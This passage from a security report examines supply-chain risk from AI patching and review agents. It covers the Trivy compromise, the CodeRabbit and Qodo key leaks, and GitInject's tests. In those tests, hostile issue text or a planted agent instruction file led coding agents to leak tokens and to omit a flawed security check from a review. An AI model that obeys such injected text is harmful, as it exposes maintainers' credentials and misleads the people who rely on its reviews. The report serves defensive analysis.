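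The government conceded in that case that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, after what it called increasingly hostile behaviour through the press. The judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation, and that the government was discussing work with the company's newest model. She did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

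On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted the Pentagon's view that Claude might prove unreliable in military operations, both because of its built-in restrictions and because the contract dispute was unresolved, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Krumins (2026) reports in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the majority also held that weighing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility. At the hearing in May, two of the judges had raised concerns about unpredictable models. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, as saying that Claude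 "might not work in ways the government wants it to work."

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces limits on the use of its product does not pose the kind of risk the law covers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The industry association CCIA also objects that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). The ruling still stood on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would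 probably take the case.

The Pentagon's memo has a point about influence. A supplier that trains a model shapes how it behaves, and tests before deployment may miss a rare or hidden behaviour. But this applies to every supplier of large models, so it can justify careful testing or using more than one supplier, but cannot by itself explain why Anthropic is a greater risk than its competitors. For that, the government needs evidence about the company's conduct or intentions, and the two courts disagreed about how much it had to show.

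The Kaspersky and Anthropic cases also differ in how much control the supplier kept. Kaspersky could update its software on customers' machines every day and received files from them, while Anthropic delivered a fixed model to the Pentagon and could not access it afterwards. Hosted patching agents are closer to Kaspersky's product in this respect, because OpenAI and Google can change theirs between scans. A customer may therefore be using a different agent from the one it tested.

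The government has also treated code written with a model differently from the model itself. The law firm Wiley, in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, reports that government lawyers told the California court that the designation in that case would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a military system. They said the Pentagon could forbid this separately. If the fear is sabotage, this leaves a large gap, because code that a model writes stays in the program after the customer stops using the model, and so would any backdoor in it.

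### How far the comparison with patching agents goes

Patching agents share the basic weakness of antivirus engines, which is that they process hostile input with high privileges. An attacker could target a Symantec customer with an email that nobody opened. Similarly, an agent that reads bug reports automatically may act on hostile text before any maintainer has seen it. Agent vendors, like antivirus vendors, have an incentive to widen what their tools read, since an agent that can use bug reports, logs and third-party code will find and fix more flaws. Many agents also run on the same few models, much as other antivirus products reused BitDefender's engine.

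The flaws in antivirus software differ from those in AI agents. A memory error has a precise location, and a programmer can correct it. Microsoft fixed CVE-2021-1647 mainly by making the engine stop when it reached an address equal to or lower than the previous one. Stone suggests that a memory-safe language such as Rust could prevent many such errors. When an agent mistakes text in a bug report for an instruction, there is no faulty line to correct. Developers can train the model to resist such text, but they cannot easily prove that it will resist the next attempt. However, hostile text may succeed with a model on one run and fail on the next, whereas Ormandy's exploit for Symantec's products worked every time.

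An attacker who exploits an antivirus engine gains one machine at a time, although Ormandy warned that a flaw like Symantec's could let an attacker take over a whole company's machines. A single successful attack on a patching agent with write access can spread much further, because the altered source code can end up with everyone who installs the program. Such an attack is also slower and easier to detect, since the repository records every change and the maintainers can inspect and reverse it. An attack on an antivirus engine can be over within seconds of a file's arrival, which leaves no time for review.

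Separating privileges, antivirus vendors' main defence, works only partly for patching agents. According to Microsoft's guide, Defender repairs infected files outside the sandbox. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over the sandboxed scanner could use the repair step to alter programs. An operator can divide a patching agent similarly: the model reads the code and writes a patch without any credentials, and a small conventional program submits it. An attacker who misled the model could then not steal the credentials or reach other repositories.

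The sandboxed scanner in Defender mainly reports what it finds, and a privileged process decides how to repair the file. In a patching agent, however, the model that reads the hostile text also writes the repair. If the text misleads the model, the patch itself contains the harmful change, and the program that holds the credentials will submit it. Keeping the credentials away from the model therefore protects them, but someone still has to check the code.

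## The Trivy compromise of March 2026

Aqua Security maintains Trivy, a free open source vulnerability scanner that many developers run automatically in their build pipelines. In March 2026, attackers altered Trivy to steal credentials from those pipelines, then used some of the credentials to break into other suppliers. Trivy did not need permission to change its users' code, but it ran alongside credentials that allowed such changes. A patching agent in a build pipeline may also run alongside such credentials.

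### A stolen token and an incomplete repair

The attack began with a workflow, a set of automated jobs that GitHub runs when something happens in a repository. GitHub normally gives few permissions to jobs started by an outsider's pull request. A project can choose a trigger that runs them with the project's own permissions instead, but if such a job also runs the outsider's code, the outsider can steal the project's credentials. Snyk (2026) describes an automated campaign that searched public repositories for this mistake. It came from a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, opened on 20 February, and its targets included Microsoft, Datadog, the CNCF and Aqua. In the same weeks, attackers targeted AI code reviewers with hostile instructions.

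Aqua could have known about the weakness. BoostSecurity Labs' *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) reports that a pipeline scanner called poutine had identified it months earlier, but nobody had fixed it. In late February, attackers used the weakness to extract a privileged access token, according to Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). Oleyarsh's *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that they made the repository private, deleted releases and published a malicious extension for a code editor. Aqua disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials.

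Aqua took a few days to replace the credentials and did not revoke all the old ones at once. Suppose a project has ten tokens, one of which can read the place where the project stores the other nine. If staff replace those nine first, a thief who holds the tenth can read the new ones. Revoking all ten before issuing replacements would lock the thief out, but every automated job would stop in the meantime. Aqua's advisory, *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), says only that the attackers could have kept their access in this way. Aqua Security's later account confirms that they kept some access through credentials that were still valid.

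### The malicious release and the redirected tags

The attackers returned on 19 March at about 17:43 UTC. They used aqua-bot, an account for Aqua's automated jobs, to start Trivy's normal release process, which built a malicious version, 0.69.4, and sent it out through the usual channels. They had switched off a validation step. They also kept the malicious code out of Trivy's main branch by having the pipeline fetch it during the build. A reviewer who read every change to the main branch would have found nothing wrong, and users who built Trivy from source were safe.

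At the same time, the attackers changed two components, trivy-action and setup-trivy, that GitHub workflows use to run and install the scanner. A workflow usually refers to such a component by a version tag, such as 0.34.0. The tag is a label for one saved state of the code, called a commit, and anyone with write access can normally move it to a different commit. The attackers moved existing tags to malicious commits, so workflows that had used the same version for years began running the malicious code even though their owners had changed nothing.

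Published counts of the redirected trivy-action tags differ. The security company Socket first reported 75 out of 76, a figure that appears in Utiera's *Trivy github actions repo compromised, infostealer added* (2026). Aqua's blog gives 76 of 77 in its timeline but 75 in a technical passage that Aqua marks as drawing on outside work. Aqua's advisory lists 76 of 77 trivy-action tags, all except 0.35.0, and all seven setup-trivy tags. It also gives exposure times for each component.

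| Component | Malicious from (UTC) | Until (UTC) | Approximate duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | 19 March, 21:42 | 3 hours |
| trivy-action, 76 of 77 tags | 19 March, 17:43 | 20 March, 05:40 | 12 hours |
| setup-trivy, all 7 tags | 19 March, 17:43 | 19 March, 21:44 | 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 on Docker Hub | 22 March, 15:43 | 23 March, 01:40 | 10 hours |

According to Aqua's timeline, the team contained the attack at about 20:38 on 19 March. By the advisory's figures, however, trivy-action remained dangerous for another nine hours. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns customers about the whole period from 19 to 23 March. That is prudent advice for someone unsure when they downloaded Trivy, but the period includes almost three days when, by Aqua's account, no malicious version was available.

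The last row of the table shows a second failure to remove the attackers. After Aqua had announced that the first wave was over, the attackers published those two versions directly to Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged programs, with credentials they had stolen separately. On the same day they made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. In the closing statement *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised on behalf of the project for failing to protect its supply chain and to respond well enough.

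Aqua found no sign that its paid products were affected. It builds them outside GitHub with separate credentials, and adopts new versions of the open source scanner only after a delay and a security review. The malicious version therefore never reached paying customers through Aqua's platform, but any who also used the open source scanner were as exposed as its other users.

### What pinning would have prevented

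Users could have protected themselves by pinning, which means naming a fixed digest instead of a tag. A digest is a long number computed from the content it identifies, so changing the content changes the number. A workflow that names a commit's digest will run exactly that commit or fail, even if someone with write access to trivy-action moves every tag in it.

Pinning a component protects a user fully only if that component pins its own dependencies too. Before 9 April 2025, trivy-action fetched setup-trivy by tag. A user who had pinned a trivy-action commit from before that date therefore got safe code, but that code downloaded a malicious installer if the workflow ran during the four hours when setup-trivy was compromised.

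In early March, after the first intrusion, Aqua had also turned on GitHub's immutable releases, a setting meant to prevent later changes to a release. According to the advisory, this setting kept tag 0.35.0 from being redirected. Aqua's blog adds a different explanation, that the tag already pointed to the code the attackers used as their base and that moving the newest tag might have drawn attention. The setting later made Aqua's recovery harder. GitHub treated the redirected tags as immutable too, so Aqua could not reuse their names after deleting them and had to publish the old versions under new ones. Aqua suspects that the attackers locked the tags deliberately.

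A pinned workflow also misses security fixes until someone updates the digest. Normal updates brought the malicious Trivy to the European Commission, but they are also how Microsoft delivered its quick antivirus repair in 2017.

A middle option is to pin dependencies and wait a little before adopting new versions. Every malicious version in the table was gone within about twelve hours, so a one-day wait would have kept out Trivy 0.69.4. Waiting alone would not have helped with the tags. They carried old version numbers, and the attackers had copied the dates and descriptions of the original commits, so a rule based only on a version's age would have let them through. Waiting also depends on other people installing the new version first and noticing the problem.

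### Why a scanner was worth taking

More than 10,000 workflow files on GitHub referenced trivy-action. Trivy was valuable to the attackers both because it was widely used and because many users ran it in pipelines that also held keys to their cloud accounts and credentials for publishing software. The malicious code collected what it could find and then let the real scan run, so users saw the output they expected.

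*Security Townhall Updates* (2026), by LiteLLM's founders Dholakia and Jaff, lists three causes that explain how this worked in the case of LiteLLM, an open source gateway that connects programs to many different language models. The pipeline installed whatever version of Trivy was current, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment held the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, which the scanning step could read but did not need.

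LiteLLM had not deliberately given Trivy permission to publish anything, but the scanner could publish because of where it ran. An inventory of Trivy's own permissions would not have revealed this. CodeMender's client could be in the same position.

### Where the stolen credentials led

Aqua attributes the March attack to TeamPCP, a cybercrime group, because the malware carried the group's name and resembled its earlier tools, but concedes that the name could be a false flag. It is less clear whether the same people ran the hackerbot-claw account, though Aqua treats both intrusions as one continuing attack. *Two Alleged 'TeamPCP' Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes a Google analyst who calls TeamPCP a community of skilled individuals rather than a structured gang. It also quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg, who describes a cycle in which the attackers put malware into a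 tool that developers use, steal the credentials of developers who make other tools, and put malware into those tools too.

On the evening of 20 March, about a day after the Trivy compromise, the security company Aikido detected a worm, a program that copies itself, in packages on npm. npm is the main registry for JavaScript code. *TeamPCP deploys CanisterWorm on NPM following Trivy compromise* (Eriksen, 2026) first counted 28 packages from one publisher and a package with 7,000 weekly downloads from another. The Hacker News (2026) added 16 packages from a third publisher. Eriksen attributes the worm to TeamPCP, while The Hacker News describes the link only as suspected. Aqua warned its users that attackers were already using stolen npm tokens to spread malware.

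The attackers also broke into the GitHub repositories of Checkmarx, another security supplier, which sells code-scanning tools. Checkmarx (2026) dates the intrusion to 19 March and traces it to Trivy, though one passage calls this only the likely route. On 23 March, the attackers used that access to redirect 35 tags of the workflow component for KICS, Checkmarx's own open source scanner. According to Wiz's *KICS GitHub Action Compromised*, the exposure lasted just under four hours and ended soon after a user reported the problem.

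Like Aqua, Checkmarx struggled to cut off the attackers' access. It discovered the intrusion on 23 March and began replacing credentials, but attackers copied data from its repositories on 30 March. On 22 April, they used cached credentials to publish another set of malicious releases, including a KICS image that stayed on Docker Hub for 28 minutes and editor extensions that stayed up for hours. On 9 May, they published a malicious plugin for Jenkins, a build system, apparently with access left over from March. Mandiant's investigators found no intrusion into Checkmarx's hosted product. Checkmarx now avoids long-lived credentials.

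On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main registry for Python code. The versions stayed there for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the attackers got in through Trivy. The uploads bypassed LiteLLM's build pipeline, so the public source code never contained the malware. LiteLLM also reports that customers who ran its official Docker image were not affected, because that image pins its dependencies.

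The best-documented victim is the European Commission. According to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on 19 March. They searched for more secrets the same day and created another access key to avoid detection. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts on 24 March and shut off the attackers' access the next day.

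By then the attackers had taken about 92 GB of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data related to websites of up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the key came from Trivy, because the dates match, the malware looked for this kind of key, and the Commission was running a compromised version at the time. The key could also have opened other Commission accounts, but investigators found no sign that the attackers did so.

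On 28 March, an extortion group called ShinyHunters published the data. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) reports that nobody yet knew whether TeamPCP had handed over its access or ShinyHunters had joined only for the extortion. If TeamPCP passes stolen credentials on, several other groups may later attack the same organisation.

### Confirmed victims and estimates

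The Commission, Checkmarx and LiteLLM have each confirmed a compromise and explained how they connect it to Trivy. Many other organisations were exposed without any known theft. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident*, for example, reports that a small number of its projects used the affected component and that it was still investigating whether they had lost any secrets. Outsiders have named other organisations as victims. An early April update to *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) relays a third party's detailed account of losses at the sports data company Sportradar, and notes that AstraZeneca had neither confirmed nor denied the attackers' claim to have breached it.

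Totals are much less certain. Hartman cites Mandiant's count of over 1,000 affected cloud software environments and a press estimate of about 500,000 machines. At a press conference in August, Australian police spoke of more than 1,000 organisations and over half a million stolen credentials, according to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). The half million refers to machines in one account and credentials in the other, so it is unclear what was counted. Krebs reports an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK that the attack on LiteLLM alone exposed secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. The police figures also cover TeamPCP's wider activity, which continued long after the Trivy compromise. In May, the group claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories.

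According to daily.dev, an analysis of 767 public repositories found that 45 (about 6%) had run the malicious code and that five of those (0.7% of the sample) had exposed secrets their owners had added, such as cloud keys. At the same rates, roughly 590 of 10,000 workflow files would have run the malware and 65 would have exposed such secrets. The sample may not be typical, and it leaves out private repositories, where companies probably keep their more valuable credentials. Still, it suggests that far fewer users lost something important in those few hours than had Trivy in their workflows. A few dozen losses were enough to cause great damage because the victims included suppliers with users of their own.

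### Bit9 and the attackers' choice of target

Thirteen years earlier, intruders had exploited another security supplier, Bit9, for a different purpose. Bit9 sold software that let a company's computers run only approved programs. Its customers' machines trusted anything signed with Bit9's code-signing certificate, a credential that proves who issued a program. In February 2013, Bit9 disclosed that intruders had used one of its certificates to sign malware, which was then found at three customers. The company admitted that it had not installed its own product on a handful of its computers. It later traced the break-in to July 2012, about six months before it noticed.

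Symantec, which studied the group responsible, concluded that the intruders attacked Bit9 because its software was keeping them out of particular customers' systems. A supplier with few customers can therefore be an attractive target if those customers are valuable and hard to attack directly.

TeamPCP, by contrast, sought wide reach. In May 2026, it offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest supply-chain attack with its worm, and Krebs reports that it scored entries by how often people downloaded the compromised packages. This is unusually direct evidence that some attackers choose targets by reach. It also counts against Nagaraj and Lee's suggestion that profit-seeking criminals may prefer many small, quiet targets to avoid police attention, although TeamPCP did attract that attention. In August, Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, whom they accuse of being principal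 participants in the group, according to *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026). The courts have not yet decided whether they are guilty.

In both cases the attackers exploited trust that customers had granted for security reasons. Bit9's customers had set their machines to accept its signature, and Trivy's users had let it into their pipelines to inspect their code. A signature shows which supplier issued a program, but not who controlled the supplier at the time. For example, attackers compromised LiteLLM again in October 2026. According to LiteLLM (2026), its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, despite the protections it had added after March.

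It is harder to say whether attackers prefer security suppliers to other suppliers. Bit9's intruders clearly had a reason to choose a security company. But the hackerbot-claw campaign searched many kinds of project for a common configuration mistake, so Trivy may have been compromised because its workflow was badly configured rather than because it was a scanner. TeamPCP exploited LiteLLM, which is not a security product, in much the same way. The Bit9 and Trivy cases are also well known because the attacks succeeded. To test for a preference, researchers would have to compare security tools with other tools that have similar reach and run in environments with similar credentials. They would also have to count failed attacks, which companies seldom publish.

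## The CodeRabbit flaw and write access to a million repositories

The attackers who altered Trivy had to collect credentials from one pipeline after another. CodeRabbit, a company whose AI service reviews pull requests, held a single key that worked for all its customers on GitHub. Researchers at Kudelski Security used a flaw in the service to obtain that key in January 2025 and published the details in August. No attacker is known to have used the key, but the flaw is the closest public precedent for an attack on a patching agent with many customers.

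### From a free trial to the private key

Once a customer installs CodeRabbit on a repository, the service reviews every new or updated pull request and posts the result as a comment. It can also run dozens of conventional analysis tools on the changed code, including Rubocop, which checks Ruby code.

*How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes an attack that needed only a free trial. Amiet connected a new private repository and opened a pull request containing an extension for Rubocop, which is a program that Rubocop loads and runs, and a configuration file that named the extension. CodeRabbit's production server ran the extension, which sent Amiet the server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts.

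These settings included credentials for CodeRabbit's database and its accounts with OpenAI and Anthropic. The most serious was the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app. GitHub warns developers that an app's private key gives access to every account that has installed the app. The holder signs a request with the key, and GitHub returns a token for one installation. Amiet says a token lasts ten minutes and GitHub says one hour, but the difference hardly matters because the holder can keep requesting new ones.

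An attacker could have used these tokens to copy private repositories, push commits and replace the files in published releases with malware. The attacker needed only a company's name on GitHub to target it. Amiet tried this on CodeRabbit, which uses its own product, and obtained a list of the company's private repositories. The researchers queried only a couple of other installations, to avoid disrupting the service.

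The million-repository figure comes from CodeRabbit's website. Amiet notes that it probably includes repositories on GitLab and other platforms, which the GitHub key could not access. By August 2025, the GitHub app had over 80,000 installations. Each covered at least one repository and some probably covered hundreds, so the key could access a very large number of repositories, even if the total was well below a million. Branch protection would have blocked direct changes to some owners' main branches, but it does not cover release files.

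### Four design choices

Four design choices made the attack possible, and changing any one of them would have kept Amiet from gaining write access to customers' code this way.

CodeRabbit let a pull request configure the tools that inspected it. This would be safe if the tools only read code, but Rubocop could also run code through its extensions. CodeRabbit could have stopped the attack by ignoring configuration files from the repository, but customers would then have lost their own checking rules. Amiet thinks it is practically impossible to block every such route across dozens of tools that keep changing.

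Rubocop also ran without isolation. CodeRabbit already had a sandbox for tools of this kind, and eventually fixed the flaw by moving Rubocop into it. The company evidently understood the risk. Three months after the report, Giannini and Gill (2025), in *50% faster merge and 50% fewer bugs*, called the code that CodeRabbit analyses untrusted "by definition" and listed Rubocop among the tools that need a sandbox. Gill is CodeRabbit's chief executive, but the article does not mention that Rubocop had recently run outside a sandbox.

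Giannini and Gill also describe two outer layers of isolation that Google's Cloud Run service puts around each server instance. Those layers could not protect CodeRabbit's secrets, which were inside them. Each instance also ran up to eight reviews at a time inside the same layers, so an attacker may have been able to read other customers' code on that instance without using any key.

The secrets were in the environment where Rubocop ran. GitHub recommends keeping an app's private key in a sign-only vault, which signs requests but never reveals the key. With that setup, an intruder on the server might still have been able to request signatures but could not have copied the key. Wilcox (2026) writes that most people gloss over this advice because many tutorials show the simpler method of loading the key directly into the program.

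CodeRabbit could have gone further and kept the key on a separate server that gave each review a token for one repository, a restriction GitHub supports. Amiet's attack would then have reached only Amiet's own test repository. Cloud providers have also made it easier to keep secrets away from untrusted code. Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* describes sandboxes that withhold environment variables and secrets by default. Google announced these sandboxes only in July 2026. Until then, developers had to build such isolation themselves, according to *Safely run AI-generated code in Cloud Run sandboxes* (Pei and Block, 2026).

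Finally, the app had write access. With read-only access, the thief could still have used the stolen key to see a huge amount of private code, but could not have changed it.

### Why a review service could change code

GitHub grants services permission to post comments separately from permission to change code. CodeRabbit explains in its installation guide, *GitHub*, that it requests write access for code review, issue management and generating pull requests.

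When Amiet found the flaw, CodeRabbit had one new feature that wrote to the codebase. CodeRabbit's *Docstrings (Beta)* describes how developers could ask the service to generate docstrings, short explanations placed in the code beside each function. CodeRabbit dates the launch to 12 December 2024, six weeks before Amiet's report. According to CodeRabbit's *Generate docstrings*, the service delivers them in a pull request, and an app needs write access to create the branch for one. CodeRabbit may have asked for the permission earlier and for other reasons. Crocodile, a small competitor, says in *GitHub Permissions* that it never modifies customers' code and needs write access only because GitHub requires it to mark comment threads as resolved.

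Customers who only wanted reviews also had to grant write access. CodeRabbit retired the docstring feature on 12 November 2026 (Releasebot, *CodeRabbit Release Notes*, 2026), but by then it had many other features that write code.

Some vendors let customers avoid this. Aikido, a security company, has a dedicated app for automatic fixes, with its own write permissions. Sentry's *GitHub App Write Access FAQ* says existing features will keep working for customers who decline the new permission. But vendors are generally moving towards wider access. Aikido's app and the Vercel app described in *New GitHub App permissions for Actions and Workflows* now also request permission to change workflow files.

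CodeRabbit added the same permission between May and November 2026. It says its agents use the permission when a customer asks them to repair a failing job or write a new workflow, and that an installation used only for reviews "never exercises this permission". An attacker with the key could use it anyway. In 2025, Amiet found that such an attacker could not edit workflow files directly, which made it harder to steal the credentials that customers' automated jobs use. The new permission removes that obstacle for customers who have accepted it.

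The service has also become a patching agent. It scans for security flaws. Its release notes, CodeRabbit (2026), describe an option added in August to commit fixes for failing jobs directly to a pull request's branch, and rules added in September that merge low-risk changes automatically. Customers have to switch the merge rules on, and they are subject to branch protection. Since November, customers have also been able to tell CodeRabbit which changes are routine so that it can approve them itself. If a customer enables all of these features, the same service may write part of a change, approve it and merge it.

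### CodeRabbit's response and what outsiders can check

Amiet reported the flaw on 24 January 2025. CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says that the company switched off Rubocop within an hour, replaced all relevant credentials within three hours and moved Rubocop into the sandbox within twelve. Amiet gives a consistent account and praises the company's speed. CodeRabbit then audited its other services, found none running outside the sandbox, and added automatic checks to stop engineers from deploying any outside it.

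Because all customers depended on one service and one key, CodeRabbit could protect them all at once, much as Microsoft did with its antivirus engine. The same arrangement made CodeRabbit a very easy target for its size. Nagaraj and Lee weigh the extra effort of breaking in against the number of customers, and here that effort was close to zero, since the attack took a free trial and one pull request. CodeRabbit had income from thousands of customers but still made a basic mistake with one tool.

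CodeRabbit's investigation found no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaw or accessed customer data. In the subtitle of its statement, the company makes a stronger claim, that "No customer data was accessed". Outsiders cannot confirm this. CodeRabbit does not say how long Rubocop had been outside the sandbox or which logs it examined. If someone had copied the key before 24 January, GitHub would have attributed the thief's actions to CodeRabbit's app, which routinely copied private repositories.

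CodeRabbit could have told the two apart only by comparing GitHub's records with its own list of reviews. In *Comment by curuinor*, an employee repeated on Hacker News that the flaw had affected no customer data, and several readers asked whether the company had made this comparison. The employee also wrote that CodeRabbit keeps the key in a vault, but did not say whether the vault is sign-only. A vault that releases the key to the server on request would leave much of the original problem in place.

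Customers can search a repository's history for unexpected commits by CodeRabbit and compare release files with trusted copies, but it is much harder to find out whether someone read private code. According to GitHub's *Accessing the audit log for your enterprise*, the log keeps Git events, such as copying a repository, for seven days and other events for 180. CodeRabbit published its statement on 19 August, the same day as Amiet's article and 207 days after the report. By then, customers who had not saved copies of the log could no longer check it for events from before the report. According to BeyondMachines' *CodeRabbit patches remote code execution flaw exposing repositories*, the flaw also had no CVE number, the identifier companies use to track known flaws.

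### Qodo's administrator key

Amiet had already found flaws in another AI review tool, Qodo Merge. Its hosted version, Qodo Merge Pro, had over 15,000 installations on GitHub and also held write access to its customers' code. *How We Exploited Qodo* (Amiet, 2026) describes how the researchers twice obtained a key with full administrator permissions on the company's Amazon cloud account.

The problem in Qodo's tool originated in a configuration library that could evaluate expressions as well as store settings. In 2024, Amiet showed that a comment on a pull request could change a setting in the open source version and expose a repository's access token. Qodo responded by blocking a list of settings. Amiet got around the list, Qodo extended it, and Amiet got around it again because the library still evaluated expressions hidden inside permitted settings.

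In April 2025, Amiet used the same weakness in the hosted version to display the server's environment variables, which included the administrator key. Qodo released a fix the next day and eventually disabled the feature that evaluated expressions, but it did not replace the key. In September, Amiet reported a different route that let the researchers run code on the production server, where they found the same key, still valid and with the same permissions. Qodo then replaced the key and had fixed all the flaws by October. Aqua also left attackers with working credentials after the first Trivy intrusion, but it had tried to replace them.

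Qodo told the researchers that the Amazon key belonged to a development environment without customer data. Amiet replied with a list of servers and secrets in the Amazon account, several with "prod" in their names, and Qodo said these were misnamed. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The answer matters less for the September flaw because, according to Amiet, an attacker who controlled the production server could have read and changed customers' repositories without the key.

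Other companies may have similar flaws. In the article on CodeRabbit, Amiet wrote that other vendors "never responded at all, and their products are still vulnerable", without naming them or saying how many there were. The two well-documented cases come from companies that responded and fixed the flaws, so they may give too favourable a picture of how vendors respond.

### The model and the software around it

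While the server was running the hostile code, CodeRabbit posted a model-written review warning of a critical security risk in the pull request. The warning did not stop the attack, because the model was only writing a comment and had no control over Rubocop.

An attacker who takes over the server running an AI agent may get the credentials for every customer, while one who misleads the agent's model can misuse only the permissions it has for its current task, and may need several attempts. Training the model better would not have protected CodeRabbit's customers, because anyone who stole CodeRabbit's key could have pushed commits to their repositories without using the model.

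Both of the 2025 attacks on Qodo also exploited ordinary software. ReversingLabs reports that Amiet and Nathan Hamiel, Kudelski's director of research, presented their findings at the Black Hat conference under the title "Owning AI‑Powered Tools with Old‑School Vulns". A review service without AI could have made the same mistakes. But AI features give vendors more reasons to request write access, and Hamiel said that AI tools often receive as much privilege as possible by default.

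An attacker could also get into the server through the model. Giannini and Gill explain that CodeRabbit's agent explores a codebase by writing scripts, which the service then runs. If hostile text in a repository led the model to write a harmful script, and the service ran it outside its sandbox, the attacker would have the same access that Amiet gained through Rubocop.

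## Attacks on coding agents through issues and pull requests

Researchers have also stolen credentials by getting an agent's model to act on hostile text. Most tested general coding agents, which projects run in GitHub workflows to review pull requests and sort issues (bug reports and requests that anyone can file on a public repository). Patching agents read the same kinds of text and often run on the same software. For example, OpenAI's Codex Security runs on the hosted version of the company's coding agent.

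### Why the agent has to read what strangers write

A patching agent that ignored input from outsiders would be much less useful. A bug report may be the only description of how to trigger a flaw, and open source projects depend on changes that outsiders propose. Even an agent that looks for flaws by itself reads code comments that other people wrote, including those in third-party components.

The model receives all this text in one sequence with its operator's instructions. Developers mark which part came from whom and train the model to give the operator's part more weight, but this training doesn't guarantee that it will. A conventional program can treat a bug report purely as data because its instructions are in separate code that the report can't change.

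A repair agent is supposed to follow some of the requests in a report. If a report says a function should accept empty file names, the agent should change the function. An operator therefore can't tell the agent to ignore every request in a report, and an attacker can try to make a harmful request look like part of the repair.

The harm depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, read untrusted content and send information out. Agents in build pipelines often meet all three conditions because they hold a repository token, read issues and post comments that anyone can see.

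### GitInject's tests on live workflows

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran eleven attack scenarios against five workflows built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open source coding agent. For each run, they created a temporary GitHub repository, submitted the hostile text as an outsider who could file issues and open pull requests but had no write access, and checked the result. The agents started without waiting for a maintainer's approval. Each provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

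Attackers used two routes. In the first, they put the text in an issue or a pull request description. In the second, they put it in the file that a project's owners use to tell coding agents how to work on the code. An outsider can add or replace this file in a pull request, and the workflow loads it with the rest of the proposed code. The agent reviewing the pull request then treats the outsider's file as the owners' instructions.

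| Model | Successful attacks through descriptions and issues | Successful attacks through the instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
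| Gemini 3.1 Pro preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Across the nine models, 4 of 30 attacks succeeded through descriptions and issues, compared with 14 of 18 through the instruction file. The wording doesn't explain the gap, since one instruction to reveal a Gemini key failed in every run when placed in a description but succeeded in every run when placed in the file.

Some attacks exposed the workflow's repository token, which GitHub's standard checkout step had left in a file that the agent could read. Others needed no credential. In one, the pull request contained a flawed security check, and the instruction file excluded that kind of code from the review. Claude did not report the flaw, although it had done so when the file was absent. Such an attack is most dangerous where the agent's approval counts towards a merge, as it can for CodeRabbit customers who switch on automatic approval.

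Isbarov and colleagues used the vendors' published configurations, except that they changed the trigger of Google's workflow so that pull requests from outsiders ran with access to the repository's secrets. The theft of the Gemini key depended on this change. A token stolen from a job with GitHub's normal, more restricted trigger may be of little use.

Nine of the attacks arrived by pull request, and the researchers measured how many still worked under different settings. Setting the checkout step not to leave its token behind stopped three and affected none of five ordinary reviews. Taking away the agent's ability to run commands stopped four, but one ordinary review needed commands and failed. Removing instruction files before the agent started stopped six. With all three settings, two attacks still worked. In one, the pull request's description misled the reviewer, and the other ran up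 the owner's bill for the model.

Only refusing automatic review to people outside a trusted list stopped all nine attacks. That removes much of the benefit of automatic review for an open source project that wants help with strangers' contributions. Limiting the agent to advice kept it from merging anything itself, but all nine attacks still achieved their original aims, so the review could have misled a person who relied on it.

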